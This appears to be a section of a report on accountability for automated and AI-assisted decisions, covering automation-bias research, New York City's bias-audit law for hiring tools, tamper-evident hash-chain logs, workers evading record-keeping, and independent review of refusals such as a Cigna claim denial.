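Officers might decide more carefully if they know that someone may read their files. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the classic experiment, in which people did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid than those who were not held accountable.

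That result depends on what people expect from whoever checks their decisions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of the older research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more carefully mainly when they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed person who cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the person wants to hear, they tend to say it. If they learn only afterwards that they must justify themselves, they tend to defend what they did. So an officer who knows that her manager wants quick refusals may respond to an audit trail by writing more convincing justifications for quick refusals.

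Newer work on AI advice also has mixed results, though it concerns pressure rather than accountability. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, financial incentives and time limits sometimes improved and sometimes worsened people's use of AI advice, depending on the explanation they saw.

None of these experiments compared people who had an audit trail with people who didn't. No published experiment seems to test directly whether an audit trail improves decisions, or whether affected people trust an institution more because it keeps one. A lender could cheaply test the effect on decisions by telling a randomly chosen half of its officers that an auditor will discuss ten of their files with them, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

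### Public reactions to audits and labels

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label certifying that an AI system had been audited increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. But participants couldn't check the audit themselves, so a careless one might have increased their trust just as much.

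Procedures can reassure people even when they offer little protection. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang. They found that the outward forms of law made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate even without independent courts or guarantees of rights. Signs of fair treatment, such as giving people a say, had a larger effect. An institution could therefore gain some trust by announcing that it keeps records, even if it never lets anyone use them.

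New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how little an audit requirement may achieve. Since July 2023, employers have had to get an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates a ratio for each group:

impact ratio = share of the group selected / share of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 20% of men and 12% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 12/20, or 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

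For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 0.8, perhaps partly because employers with bad results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts and practitioners and found that auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software companies.

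In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how New York City enforces the law. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Job seekers in the earlier choice experiment valued a bias audit less than any other safeguard, which is perhaps understandable given these findings.

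### Privacy, surveillance and reasons written for the file

A full audit trail contains a lot of information about the applicant, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read it. If the bank recorded false data, the applicant is entitled to have it corrected, but a reviewer needs to see the false entry to understand why Weber refused the application. The bank can add the correction, restrict access to the old entry and make sure that no later decision uses it.

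Officers have reason to worry too, because a log of minutes and clicks that helps an auditor find careless reviews would also let a manager push everyone to work faster, as Cigna's scorecards might have done. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Most (58) said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

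The researchers recruited participants online, most with five years' experience or less, and asked about many kinds of system. The percentages may not apply to lenders, but the kinds of evasion probably do. Chappidi and colleagues also describe office workers who respond to attendance rules by tapping in with their cards, having a coffee and leaving. An officer who knows the lender times her reviews can leave a file open during lunch. If she has to give a reason, she can reuse one that nobody has ever questioned, such as "missed payment is too recent".

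Software can make it harder to change records afterwards. In a hash chain, the program calculates a short code from each entry and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes Weber's first decision from "approve" to "refuse", the code for that entry no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. The lender could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. *Decision Trace Schema* mentions a clinical logging system that uses this method and takes about three milliseconds to verify an event. These methods cannot detect a reason that was already untrue when the officer typed it.

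The lender can reduce the pressure on staff by giving the timing data only to auditors and using the data to choose which files to discuss rather than to rank officers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes similar questions in its compliance checklist, such as who may read or export the logs and whether the system raises an alarm if someone tampers with them.

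### What a reviewer needs to see

Affected people usually see little of the record. The applicant gets a letter, while the lender keeps the explanation shown to Weber, Weber's first decision and the list of documents she opened. Some of this is hard to share because it also concerns Weber, so the applicant depends on a reviewer who can see it on the applicant's behalf.

Abiri argues that people accept authority more readily when they can get a credible review of a decision, which requires an impartial reviewer, a deadline and a remedy that works. The reviewer also needs guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model if the decision depended on it. If the institution can choose what the reviewer sees, it can keep its worst mistakes out of the review, and people who notice this will think the appeal is only for show. Abiri cites the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to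 review its decisions about posts on its platforms, and says the board's dependence on Meta can limit its access to data.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, needed an independent review as well as access to records before Cigna would cover his blood test. Cigna first refused to pay for the test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Both reviewers apparently had his records, but only the outside doctor was independent of Cigna.

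Access can also make a reviewer's judgement less independent. If Jonas Brandt first reads that a colleague refused the loan because of a recent missed payment, he may look for reasons to agree with her. The lender could show him the facts and the new evidence first, ask for his view, and only then show him Weber's decision and reasons. He would still see everything, and the lender would have a record of his view before he knew her decision.
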